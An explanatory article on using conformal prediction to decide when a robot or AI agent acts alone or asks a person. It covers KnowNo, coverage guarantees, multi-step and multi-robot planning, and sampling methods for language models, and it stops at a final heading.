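# Conformal prediction as a rule for when an AI system should ask a person

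## What is conformal prediction, and when does it tell a system to ask?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of guesses, and lets the user fix in advance how often the set may leave out the right answer. Some AI systems use the size of the set to decide whether to act alone or ask a person. In the usual example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The plastic bowl is safe to heat, but the metal one could ruin the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this scene to introduce a system called KnowNo. In KnowNo, a large language model proposes several next steps, and the robot asks for help unless exactly one of them passes a statistical test.

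Doubt about the next step can have two sources. The instruction may be ambiguous because it fits either bowl, and no amount of training would reveal which one the speaker means. The model may also lack knowledge. If there is only one bowl on the counter, made of a material that hardly appears in the training data, the instruction is clear but the model's prediction about whether the bowl can be heated is unreliable. Only the speaker can settle the ambiguity, whereas a label on the underside of the bowl might supply the missing knowledge. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of refusal to predict. Ambiguity rejection applies where categories overlap or the training data contain wrong labels, and novelty rejection applies where a case is rare or conditions have changed since training. The two-bowl example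 is partly a mixture of the two sources, because a model that knew well what microwaves do to metal would give the metal bowl little weight, and much of the ambiguity would disappear.

A language model's own confidence is a poor trigger for asking a question because it depends on sentence length. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. Long sentences are therefore less probable than short ones, whatever they mean. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token plan scores 0.59 and a ten-token plan scores 0.35. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four candidate options, the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model then gives a probability for a single letter rather than a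 whole sentence.

That solves the problem of length, but it doesn't tie the probability to how often the model is right: an option with a confidence of 0.8 may be correct in 60% of such cases, or in 95%. The 2023 experiments, on a Google model that newer ones have long since replaced, give an idea of the gap. The researchers built comparison lists by adding options, most likely first, until the confidences summed to 1−ε, where ε (the error level) is the share of failures the user is willing to accept. In a task of sorting food on a table, they had to set ε at 0.42 for these lists to match the planning error rate that conformal prediction reached with ε at 0.25. They also tried asking the model whether it was "certain" or "uncertain". This worked well at some success levels, but it gives the user no way to choose the level.

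### Setting the threshold

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gave the method its standard form in their book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), after nearly a decade of work by Vovk, Gammerman and others. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reports that Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the book. The original version retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical with a large language model. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues published a variant that needs less computation, split conformal prediction, which leaves the model unchanged and requires only a batch of examples it wasn't trained on.

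1. Collect N past cases with known right answers, the calibration set. For the robot, each case holds a scene, an instruction, a list of candidate options and a mark against the right one. The model must not have trained on these cases.
2. For each case compute a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model put little weight on what turned out to be correct.
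3. Choose ε, sort the N scores from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold.
4. In a new case, compute 1 minus the confidence for every candidate option and keep each option whose score is no higher than the threshold. The options that remain form the prediction set.
5. If the set is a singleton, meaning that it holds exactly one option, carry that option out. Otherwise ask a person.

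As an example with invented numbers, suppose N is 19, ε is 0.1, and the calibration scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.93. The formula gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.79. Any option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 stays in the prediction set.

With the two bowls, the model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to the metal bowl, 0.08 to both bowls, 0.03 to moving the plastic bowl to the sink, and 0.04 to "an option not listed here". Two options are above 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

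### Why the right option usually stays in the set

This procedure guarantees coverage of at least 1−ε, where coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right option. The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this. So do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next, so the assumption is somewhat weaker than independence. For the robot, it means that each of the 19 calibration scenes and the new scene was equally likely to come last. The assumption would fail if the calibration scenes came from a tidy test kitchen and the new one came from a cluttered family home.

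Suppose someone reveals the right option in the new case and we score it, which gives 20 scores including the 19 from calibration. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The prediction set leaves out the right option only if its score is above the 18th-lowest calibration score, which means it ranks 19th or 20th among all 20. The chance of a miss is therefore 2/20, or exactly 0.1.

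For any N and ε, as long as the rank does not exceed N, the same reasoning gives

P(right option in the set) = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ / (N+1) ≥ 1−ε.

Rounding up can lift coverage above 1−ε by at most 1/(N+1). Ties between scores can only push it higher.

The "+1" in the formula matters most when there are few calibration cases. With ten cases and ε = 0.1, the formula picks the tenth-lowest score. The right option in a new case will score at or below it with probability 10/11, about 91%, which meets the 90% target. The ninth-lowest score would cover nine of the ten calibration cases, but the probability for a new case would be only 9/11, about 82%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the error rate on the calibration set as a noisy estimate of the true one, and the correction allows for that noise by making the rule slightly more conservative.

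This argument does not depend on how good the model is, but a worse model produces larger sets. If it often gives the right option little weight, the calibration scores are high, the threshold rises, and more options stay in the set in every new case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise and the set is a random selection of answers just large enough to contain the right one often enough. Ren and colleagues saw a milder version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was biased towards the options lettered D and E over A and B. The plans still met the target success rate, but the system asked for help on 86% of tasks, against 67% with the Google model. A model whose confidences are true probabilities would give the smallest sets on average, but not necessarily the fewest questions, because the system still has to ask when a set shrinks from four options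 to two.

### What the average leaves open

The coverage guarantee is an average, called marginal coverage, over all the new cases the system might meet and all the calibration sets someone might have collected. Either average can mislead a user who thinks "90%" applies to the current scene.

Coverage is an average over cases, so a procedure can reach its target and still fail a whole group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure whose sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B has 90% coverage. A household robot could likewise be right about every plate and wrong about every bowl. The score in the bowl example, 1 minus confidence, is somewhat prone to this problem because it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Other scores spread the errors more evenly, but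 no method can guarantee 1−ε coverage for every possible input without further assumptions about the data.

Coverage also depends on luck in drawing the calibration set. A robot's owner collects one batch of examples and uses the threshold computed from it from then on. For independent cases without ties, long-run coverage varies from batch to batch according to a Beta distribution. With 19 cases and ε = 0.1, its mean is 90%, but the owner has about an 8% chance of drawing a batch that gives long-run coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

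The 95% in a 95% prediction set applies to the procedure as a whole, so a particular set can be more or less likely than that to contain the truth. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains this limit in terms of betting. Before seeing any data, someone can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the set will contain the truth. After seeing the set, they may want to withdraw the offer. An empty set, for example, is certain to be wrong, and a set that contains every possible answer is certain to be right.

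The user probably cares most about the error rate of the actions that nobody checks, and that rate is not ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues study this for problems with two possible answers. A set with both answers always contains the right one and an empty set never does, so all other misses come from singletons. If coverage is exactly 1−ε, the error rate among singletons is (ε − e)/s, where e is the share of empty sets and s is the share of singletons. If ε is 0.1, no sets are empty, and half are singletons, one in five of the unchecked actions is wrong. With more than two options, larger sets can also miss the right answer, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate among singletons.

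### How caution produces questions

Lowering ε allows fewer misses, so the threshold rises and the prediction set includes more options. The table shows the results at five error levels for the same 19 scores and two bowls.

| ε | Rank of the score | Threshold | Confidence an option needs | Options that stay | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | none available | 0 | all five | asks |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.07 | plastic, metal, both bowls | asks |
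| 0.10 | 18 | 0.79 | 0.21 | plastic, metal | asks |
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | plastic | acts |
| 0.30 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.52 | none | asks |

When ε is 0.04, the threshold would be the 20th of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every option stays. This happens whenever ε is below 1/(N+1), so if a user has 19 examples and wants fewer than 5% misses, the robot will ask every time.

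If the user accepts failure in a quarter of cases, a setting of 0.25, the robot no longer asks and heats the plastic bowl. Its confidence is 0.44 for the plastic bowl and 0.41 for the metal one. If those two confidences were swapped, it would microwave the metal bowl without asking. A user who chooses this setting accepts that some failures will be of this kind, and the formula counts a ruined microwave the same as a bowl in the wrong place.

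In the last row, where ε is 0.30, an option needs a confidence of 0.52 and neither bowl has it, so the set is empty. An empty set means that every option, including the right one, falls short of the threshold. Under a rule that acts only on singletons, the robot then asks without a shortlist to offer, even though the user tolerates more error. In this scene the robot acts alone only if ε is at least 0.25 and below 0.30. The upper end of that range, the smallest ε at which the set is empty, is called the credibility of the prediction. Low credibility suggests that the case is unlike the calibration cases. The user must still choose ε beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the scene would void the guarantee.

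Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat two surviving labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of a novel case. The bowl example shows why a system should not rely too heavily on this distinction. The empty set in the last row came from ambiguity alone, because two good options had split the available confidence between them. Missing knowledge can also produce a large set, if the model spreads its confidence thinly over every option and the threshold is generous. The size of the set is a good reason to ask, but weaker evidence about what to ask. A system that has to choose between "which bowl do you mean?" and "is this bowl safe to heat?" needs some other source of information.

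### A fixed cut-off, and approval for everything

A simpler design would let the robot act whenever its confidence in its top option exceeds a fixed number, say 0.8. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a classifier should refuse to answer. Such a cut-off is the best possible rule when the confidences are true probabilities, but with a model's raw confidences, nobody can say in advance what error rate a cut-off of 0.8 will produce.

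Conformal prediction also ends in a cut-off on confidence, 0.21 in the example, but it sets the level of confidence first and then adjusts the prediction to fit, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The cut-off applies to every option, not only the top one. A robot with a fixed cut-off of 0.4 for its top option would heat the plastic bowl at 0.44 without considering the metal one at 0.41. The calibrated cut-off of 0.21 is much lower, but the robot still asks because both bowls clear it. If one option has 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the robot acts at once under the calibrated cut-off but would ask for help under a fixed cut-off of 0.8.

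Other systems require a person to approve every action. That design needs no calibration set or exchangeability assumption, and its help rate is 100% of steps. Conformal prediction reaches the same help rate when ε is so small that every set contains every option, as in the first row of the table. With a larger ε, the system acts without asking when the set contains only one option, so the person loses the chance that constant approval gives them to stop an action when the model is confident and wrong.

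## How does a robot use the rule, in one step and over many?

KnowNo was, as far as Ren and colleagues knew, the first system to apply conformal prediction to plans written in language, and later planners for robot teams built on its design. Once the threshold or the person has determined the action, a control program turns the sentence describing it into movements of the arm. The guarantee covers the choice of sentence but not the movements, and this made a visible difference when the team, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, ran the system on real robots.

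### From an instruction to a short list

An object detector lists what is on the counter, and the program puts the list into a prompt with the person's instruction, so the language model works only from text. The prompt also contains a few worked examples from other scenes, each with four possible actions that differ in meaning. Suppose the counter holds a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and the person asks the robot to put the Coke in the drawer, but there are two drawers. The model might generate the options of picking up the Coke, putting it in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer, or picking up the Pepsi. The program adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five lettered options, because a model may be biased toward certain letters. It then prompts the model again for the letter of the correct option.

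Scoring single letters removes the penalty on long sentences and reduces a problem with paraphrase. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" describe the same action. A model that scores whole sentences divides its confidence between the two wordings and looks less certain than it is. If the options all differ in meaning, low confidence is more likely to reflect real doubt about what to do.

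Ren and colleagues measured the effect by running the same calibration on sentence scores. In their simulation, a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls around a tabletop, and the instructions are vague about an object's name, its position or the number of objects. The table gives the help rate as a share of tasks, with ε set to 0.15.

| What the instruction leaves vague | Variance in option length | Letter score | Raw sentence probability | Sentence score adjusted for length |
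|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name ("receptacle" for a bowl) | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Position ("next to" the bowl) | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number ("a few" blocks) | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Where the options varied most in length, the sentence scores were useless and the robot asked a person every time. But adjusting for length did not help, so length can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidences are also more accurate when it answers a multiple-choice question.

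The letter score needs the model's token probabilities, which many current commercial models don't expose, as Derner notes in *CATWAY* (2026). A substitute is to ask the question several times and count the answers. Ren and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 20 variants of the prompt, which took 20 times as much computation. It worked well at moderate success levels, but in some scenes the model never picked the right option in the 20 trials. That option then had a confidence of zero, and asking for more help could not raise the success rate any further. Derner had a related problem with ten samples, which often all agree and so give a very coarse measure of doubt.

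When more than one option remains, the program turns the list into an ordinary question. If the options are to put the peanut butter on the blue plate or the green one, the robot might ask whether the person likes peanut butter. The person picks the right option if it is in the set. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person says what the robot should do instead, and if the set contains nothing suitable, the person halts the robot. The robot can only act or ask, but Derner's more recent system can also refuse unsafe or impossible instructions, with a separate penalty for refusing.

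### The guarantee for a single decision

The guarantee applies to scenarios, each consisting of an environment, an instruction and a goal. The goal is what the person wants, which the instruction may specify only in part. If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the robot will choose the right plan with probability at least 1−ε.

If the set contains only the right option, the robot chooses correctly by itself. If the set contains the right option among others, the person picks the right one. The robot can therefore fail only when the right option is missing from the set, and the coverage guarantee limits the chance of that to ε.

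This allowance of ε covers two kinds of failure. If the set holds a single wrong option, the robot carries it out without asking. If it holds several wrong options and no right one, the person sees that none will do and stops the robot, so the task fails but nothing gets damaged. The guarantee limits the combined probability of these failures, but not how that probability is split between them.

The argument also relies on the person always answering correctly. Ren and colleagues list this among the system's limitations and suggest modeling human error in future versions.

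### A promise for one calibration set

The ordinary guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so strictly speaking the robot needs a fresh batch of examples before every new decision. That would be impractical in a home, since labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps. They therefore used a stronger guarantee, which Vovk published in 2012 and which holds for one batch that the robot keeps. It adds a second number, δ, the accepted risk that the batch gives less than the promised coverage. With N = 400 and δ = 0.01, the user can be 99% sure that the batch gives the promised coverage from then on.

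The price is a stricter setting. Call the error level that goes into the threshold formula the working ε. For a batch of N examples, coverage will with probability 1−δ be at least

the δ-quantile of Beta(N+1−v, v), where v = ⌊(N+1) × working ε⌋

and the brackets mean "round down". To promise 85%, the user looks for the largest v that keeps this quantile at or above 0.85. With 400 examples, v = 44 gives about 0.851 and v = 45 gives about 0.848, so v must be 44. The working ε is then 44/401, or about 0.11, instead of 0.15. The threshold moves from the 341st smallest calibration score to the 357th.

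The extra 16 ranks allow for chance variation in the calibration scores. Of 400 calibration scores, an average of 340, give or take about 7, will be at or below the score that would cover exactly 85% of future cases. A threshold at rank 341 is too low if 341 or more are at or below that score (about a 48% chance). A threshold at rank 357 is too low only if 357 or more are (under a 1% chance). Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, find their rank with this kind of binomial count.

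Small calibration sets can't guarantee 85% coverage with 99% certainty. Even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, the probability that coverage falls below 85% is 0.85 to the power N, where N is the number of calibration examples, and it takes 29 examples to bring that under 1%. With the 19 examples of the bowl scene, a user could promise at most about 78% coverage at 99% certainty.

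Under the stricter setting, the robot misses the right option in about 11% of cases on average, although the user has agreed to 15%. The user answers somewhat more questions than the 15% target requires, in exchange for protection against a bad batch.

### How errors add up over many steps

Most household jobs take more than one decision. If a robot is right in 95% of its steps and a job has ten steps, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so about four jobs in ten go wrong.

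The multiplication assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which they seldom are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two steps depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of one half is calibrated for both, and the product is one quarter. But the job succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the job's true success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same job, to 95%, if all ten steps always fail together. A user who calibrates each step separately still can't tell where in this range the true rate lies.

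A more basic problem is that the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later. If it puts a donut on the green plate at the third step, both the table and the text of the next prompt change. Steps within a job are therefore not exchangeable with one another, and the proof of coverage no longer applies to them. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier robotics research handled this in two ways. Some methods guaranteed safety only on average over the steps. Others divided the permitted error among the steps, so with ε at 0.15, each step of a ten-step job was allowed 0.015. This division is valid however the errors are related, but Ren and colleagues consider it too conservative.

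### Scoring a job by its worst step

KnowNo uses the same formula but counts each whole job as one case in the calibration set. Jobs drawn from the same distribution are exchangeable, even though the steps within a job are not.

1. Collect N jobs. For each step, record the situation that arises when all earlier steps were correct, the candidate options, and the right one.
2. In each job, find the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option. One minus that confidence is the nonconformity score of the whole job.
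3. Sort the N job scores and choose the threshold by the same rule as before.
4. In a new job, apply that one threshold at every step, act on singletons and ask otherwise.

Suppose a calibration job is to sort a pear, a cracker and an apple onto two plates by the person's taste (the numbers are invented). The model has 0.92 confidence in the right plate for the pear and 0.88 for the cracker, but only 0.35 for the apple, because nobody has told it whether the person likes apples. The job's score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the threshold from all the calibration jobs is 0.70, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30 to stay in the set at any step of a new job.

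Calibration now concerns complete plans, but a robot sees one step at a time and can't wait until the job is over to construct its prediction set. Ren and colleagues show that it can build the set step by step. At each step, the model has some confidence f in the option that a plan picks. A complete plan belongs to the prediction set for the whole job if its lowest f is at least the cut-off c, which is 0.30 in the example. The lowest f is at least c exactly when every f in the plan is. A plan therefore belongs to the set for the whole job exactly when its option at each step belongs to that step's own set.

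The calibration jobs contain only situations that follow correct steps. After a wrong move, the table may look like nothing in the calibration set, and the threshold gives no guarantee about the next decision. The proof therefore uses the course the job would take if every step were right. With probability at least 1−ε, every right option along that course passes the threshold. In that case, the first set contains the right option, the robot or the person picks it, and the job stays on the correct course at each step until the end. Otherwise, the right option is missing from a set somewhere along that course, and the job counts as failed whatever the later sets contain.

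The guarantee treats every wrong step as final. Lin and colleagues note that this doesn't fit software agents that retry failed actions, and it wouldn't fit a robot that moved a misplaced donut to the right plate either. When mistakes can be reversed, the actual success rate can be higher than the guaranteed rate.

The robot asks more questions when jobs have more steps. Each extra step is another chance for the model to do badly, so long jobs tend to have high scores and raise the threshold for every step. If errors were independent and all steps equally hard, 85% success over ten steps would require about 98.4% coverage at each step, barely less than the 98.5% required if the allowed error were simply divided by ten. Using the worst-step score helps more when errors cluster, for instance when a vague instruction makes every step of one job difficult while the next job is easy. The calibration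 scores then reflect the clustering, and the threshold can be lower. The guarantee still averages over jobs, so if short and long jobs share one threshold, the long ones can fail more often than ε while the short ones fail less often.

### When several options would do

So far each step has had exactly one right option, but a step can have several. If a person asks for a cola and there are a Coke and a Pepsi on the counter, either will do, and the set needs to contain only one of them. For each calibration example, Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the right one, then calibrate as usual. The probability that the set contains the acceptable option with the highest confidence is then guaranteed to be at least 1−ε.

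Over several steps, an early choice can change what is acceptable later. A robot that has to pick up a blue, a yellow and a green block may start with any of them, but its acceptable options for the second step depend on which block it picked up first. The acceptable plans therefore form a tree. The method keeps one branch by following the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step, then scores that branch by its lowest-confidence step.

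Because of the pruning, a person who chooses freely can leave the branch for which the threshold was calculated, even by making a good choice. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence and asks the person to pick the highest acceptable one. The rule also makes the robot ask unnecessary questions. If the Coke and the Pepsi both pass the threshold, the robot asks which to bring, even though the person would be happy with either.

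### Tests on a table and in a kitchen

The first hardware test used a single robot arm and 28 toy food items. In each trial, three items lay on the table, and the arm had to put the ones the person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The researchers simulated a person who likes eggs and most fruit and dislikes donuts and sweets. They revealed only some of these preferences in the prompt, so the robot had to guess or ask about the rest. They set the target at 75% and ran 50 trials for each method.

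The kitchen test used a mobile robot in front of a counter with drawers, waste bins and a microwave. Each job took one decision, and the target was 85%. Some instructions were clear. Others allowed several answers, did not specify which drawer, involved a hazard, or depended on working out what "it" meant.

Both tests compared KnowNo with the uncalibrated method that adds options to a list until their confidences reach a set total. That method was tuned in simulation to plan as well as KnowNo, so that their help rates could be compared.

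| Test and method | Plan success | Task success | Help, share of steps | Help, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Table, uncalibrated list | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Table, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated list | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets and asked for help less often than the uncalibrated list did. The results can't confirm the guarantee precisely, because a 74% success rate over 50 trials has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The researchers also drew the calibration and test scenes from the same written collection of objects, goals and instructions, so exchangeability held by design. For real use, Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration examples in the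 home, with the owner stating each time what they meant.

The help rates are high. On the table, the robot finished only four jobs in 50 (8%) without a question. A robot that never asked and always took the likeliest option planned 41% of the jobs correctly, so in roughly a third of all jobs (41% minus 8%) KnowNo asked although its best guesses would have been right throughout. The same subtraction for the kitchen gives about 29%. The rates are high partly because the researchers wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous. In another test, with a two-armed robot, every instruction was ambiguous, and the robot asked for help in 92% of cases and planned correctly in 84%.

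The robot sometimes failed without asking a question. In one kitchen trial, a person told it to put the soda in the drawer without specifying which one. The prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, because the model was biased towards top drawers. The person did mean the top drawer, but if they had meant the middle one, the set would have been the same and the robot would have used the wrong drawer without asking. The guarantee allows such errors as long as they and all other misses together stay within ε.

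Changing the language model affected how often the robot asked for help more than how often it planned correctly. GPT-3.5 asked for help on 86% of kitchen tasks but still planned 87% of them correctly. A version of the Google model with extra training in following instructions produced smaller sets, with 1.86 options on average instead of 2.22, but it asked just as often. Most of the reduction came from sets of three or four options. Smaller sets may make the person's choice easier, but the robot still has to ask unless only one option is left.

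### Why good plans still failed

In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Its control program carried out a correct instruction about 86% of the time, and 0.87 × 0.86 is about 0.75, close to the measured result. On the table, the arm failed once in the 50 KnowNo trials and twice in the 50 trials with the uncalibrated list, which accounts exactly for the gaps of two and four points between plan success and task success.

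Asking a person for help does not prevent slips of the kitchen robot's arm, so a user who wanted the robot to complete 85% of its tasks would need better planning to make up for them. If the slips are unrelated to planning errors, the plans would need to be right in about 98.8% of cases. That is just possible with 400 calibration examples and δ at 0.01, if the threshold is set at the single highest score, but the robot would then ask about almost everything.

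Perception also falls outside the guarantee, since the proof assumes that the text in the prompt describes the scene correctly. In the tabletop tests, the object detector often confused the toy peanut butter with the toy meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such lookalikes in the same scene. They also put clear tape on the donut and the waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, including the one with the plastic bowl and the microwave, they gave the robot the objects' positions and scripted its movements. Ren and colleagues list perception and control as limitations and propose including the uncertainty of each in the calibration.

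### Teams of robots

Treating a team of robots as one robot that does several things at once gives the model too many joint actions to score. In the simulated household used by Yiannis Kantaros and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, each robot can choose among 28 actions, so two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. The model could instead write four joint options, as in KnowNo. But in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) found that GPT-3.5 produced at least one valid option in 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and only 20% for ten. Asking for up to ten options instead of four hardly helped the team of three.

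Their planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model is given the task and all choices made so far, including teammates' choices in the current round, and scores the 28 actions on a fixed menu. A mission of ten rounds with three robots is then a sequence of 30 decisions, so KnowNo's method applies directly. The mission's score comes from the worst of its 30 decisions, and the same threshold applies to every robot in every round. Since each robot has its own prediction set, the person can see which robot is uncertain, and between which actions.

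Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 110 missions with teams of up to 15 robots. They avoided the problem of the fixed calibration set by drawing 30 fresh calibration missions for each test mission, and they repeated the procedure 50 times. With GPT-3.5, 94.6% of plans were correct at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target. Some excess is unavoidable at the 95% target because, with 30 calibration missions, the formula sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, which gives an average coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%.

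The robots asked for help in 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. These figures are not directly comparable with KnowNo's 58% of steps, because the tasks were different and the instructions were deliberately less ambiguous, with most simply naming objects and destinations. The rates are also per decision, so at 4.4% a robot would still ask four or five questions in a mission of 100 decisions. With a weaker model, Llama 2 7B (an open model from 2023), the robots asked for help in 25% of decisions at the lower target and 40% at the higher one. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes finetuning the language model itself.

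A direct comparison with the team-as-one-robot approach was feasible only for two robots. The table gives the help rates for two open models.

| Model and target | S-ATLAS | Team as one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 80% | 16% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, 90% | 29% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, 80% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, 90% | 8% | 30% |

If the S-ATLAS rates are for single robots' decisions, as the earlier ones are, each round has two chances to ask. Even doubled, the rates are well below the rival method's. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shorter menus, because they noticed that more options generally lead to more questions. Planning was also faster with S-ATLAS, taking three or four minutes compared with 23 or 24 for the rival.

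In S-ATLAS, a robot whose set contains more than one action can ask the team to choose again in a different order before it turns to a person. In one mission, a bottle of water was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, its set contained only going to the fridge. A single reordering resolved the uncertainty in two of the five missions where Wang and colleagues tried it.

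Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order of the robots varies in the calibration missions too. But the calibration orders are random, whereas a team that reorders until every set is a singleton chooses its order by the result. Each new attempt is another chance for a confident wrong answer, and the calibration doesn't account for that. Their tests of the success rate don't settle the matter, because they switched reordering off to reduce computation.

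Like KnowNo, S-ATLAS assumes that the robots carry out every action without error. It also assumes that the positions of all objects are known and fixed. Later research on robot teams has used conformal prediction for purposes other than asking a person. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *CommCP*, robots search a house together and use the threshold to decide which observations to pass on to a teammate. A robot sends no message if it has seen nothing relevant enough.

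Cherenson and Panagou relax the worst-step score. Under that score, the whole mission counts as a failure if one robot has one bad moment, which becomes a harsh standard as the team grows. They instead score each robot by its own worst moment and let the user decide how many robots may fail. If four of five robots are enough to track a target, the mission's score is the second-highest of the five, so one robot losing the target no longer raises the threshold for the rest.

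## Does the method work for chatbots, software agents and medical images?

The robots described so far chose among four or five written options, or from a fixed menu of 28 actions. Chatbots and software agents have no such list. A chatbot can phrase an answer in countless ways, and a software agent can issue countless tool calls, which are commands to other programs that include details such as a file name or a date. The system has to write some candidate options before it can apply a threshold to them, and the prediction set can contain only those candidates.

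### Writing, merging and scoring the options

The usual way to get candidates is to run the model on the same request 10 or 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Many of the samples will mean the same thing, so the program has to merge those before it counts the options.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. Six of ten samples delete an old draft, in three different wordings, and four move it to an archive. If the program removes only exact duplicates and the threshold then excludes archiving, three wordings of the same deletion remain and the agent asks a pointless question. Merging too freely is worse, because the program may count deleting and archiving as one option, clearing away the draft, and act without asking.

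Merging by meaning usually takes another call to a language model, which can make either mistake. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by including the merging step in the calibration. If merging loses the right answer in a calibration case, that case counts as a miss and the threshold becomes more cautious.

When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, the program can score each option by counting how many sampled answers agree with it or by asking the model how confident it is. For agents, stated confidence may be a poor score. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

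### Sampling until an acceptable answer is likely

Victor Quach and colleagues introduced conformal language modelling in 2023 for free-text tasks such as chest X-ray reports and trivia questions. Their system samples answers from a language model one at a time. It discards an answer that has a low probability under the model or closely resembles an earlier one, and it stops when a confidence score for the collected set is high enough. Calibration fixes all three cut-offs so that the final set contains an acceptable answer in at least 1−ε of new cases. The guarantee assumes exchangeable cases. Like KnowNo's, it holds for one fixed calibration set with a chosen level of certainty.

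Conf-Gen needs only one threshold for this task. It collects samples until the best one's score passes the threshold, then removes exact duplicates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared it with the method from Quach's team on 17,944 trivia questions, using 2,000 of them for calibration and an open model from 2023, LLaMA-13B. Both methods met their targets, and Conf-Gen's lists were shorter at most targets up to 84%. The comparison slightly favours Conf-Gen because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, which is weaker than the guarantee Quach's team gave.

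At targets of 85% and above, Conf-Gen's threshold became infinite and the system returned all 20 answers the model had sampled for each question. This implies that none of the 20 was right for about 15% of the calibration questions. No threshold can help with these questions, because a threshold only selects among answers the model has already sampled. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also tried forcing the model to give a different answer each time, but this made the lists longer, because the model's first answer was often right and most questions had few other right answers.

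The formal guarantee can still hold when the right answer is not among the options, if the definition of success changes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest adding an "abstain" option and counting any set that contains it as acceptable. A 95% guarantee then means that in 95% of cases the set will either contain a right answer or include "abstain", which indicates that a right answer may be missing. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" has a similar role, except that the person then supplies the missing option.

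### Declining when the samples disagree

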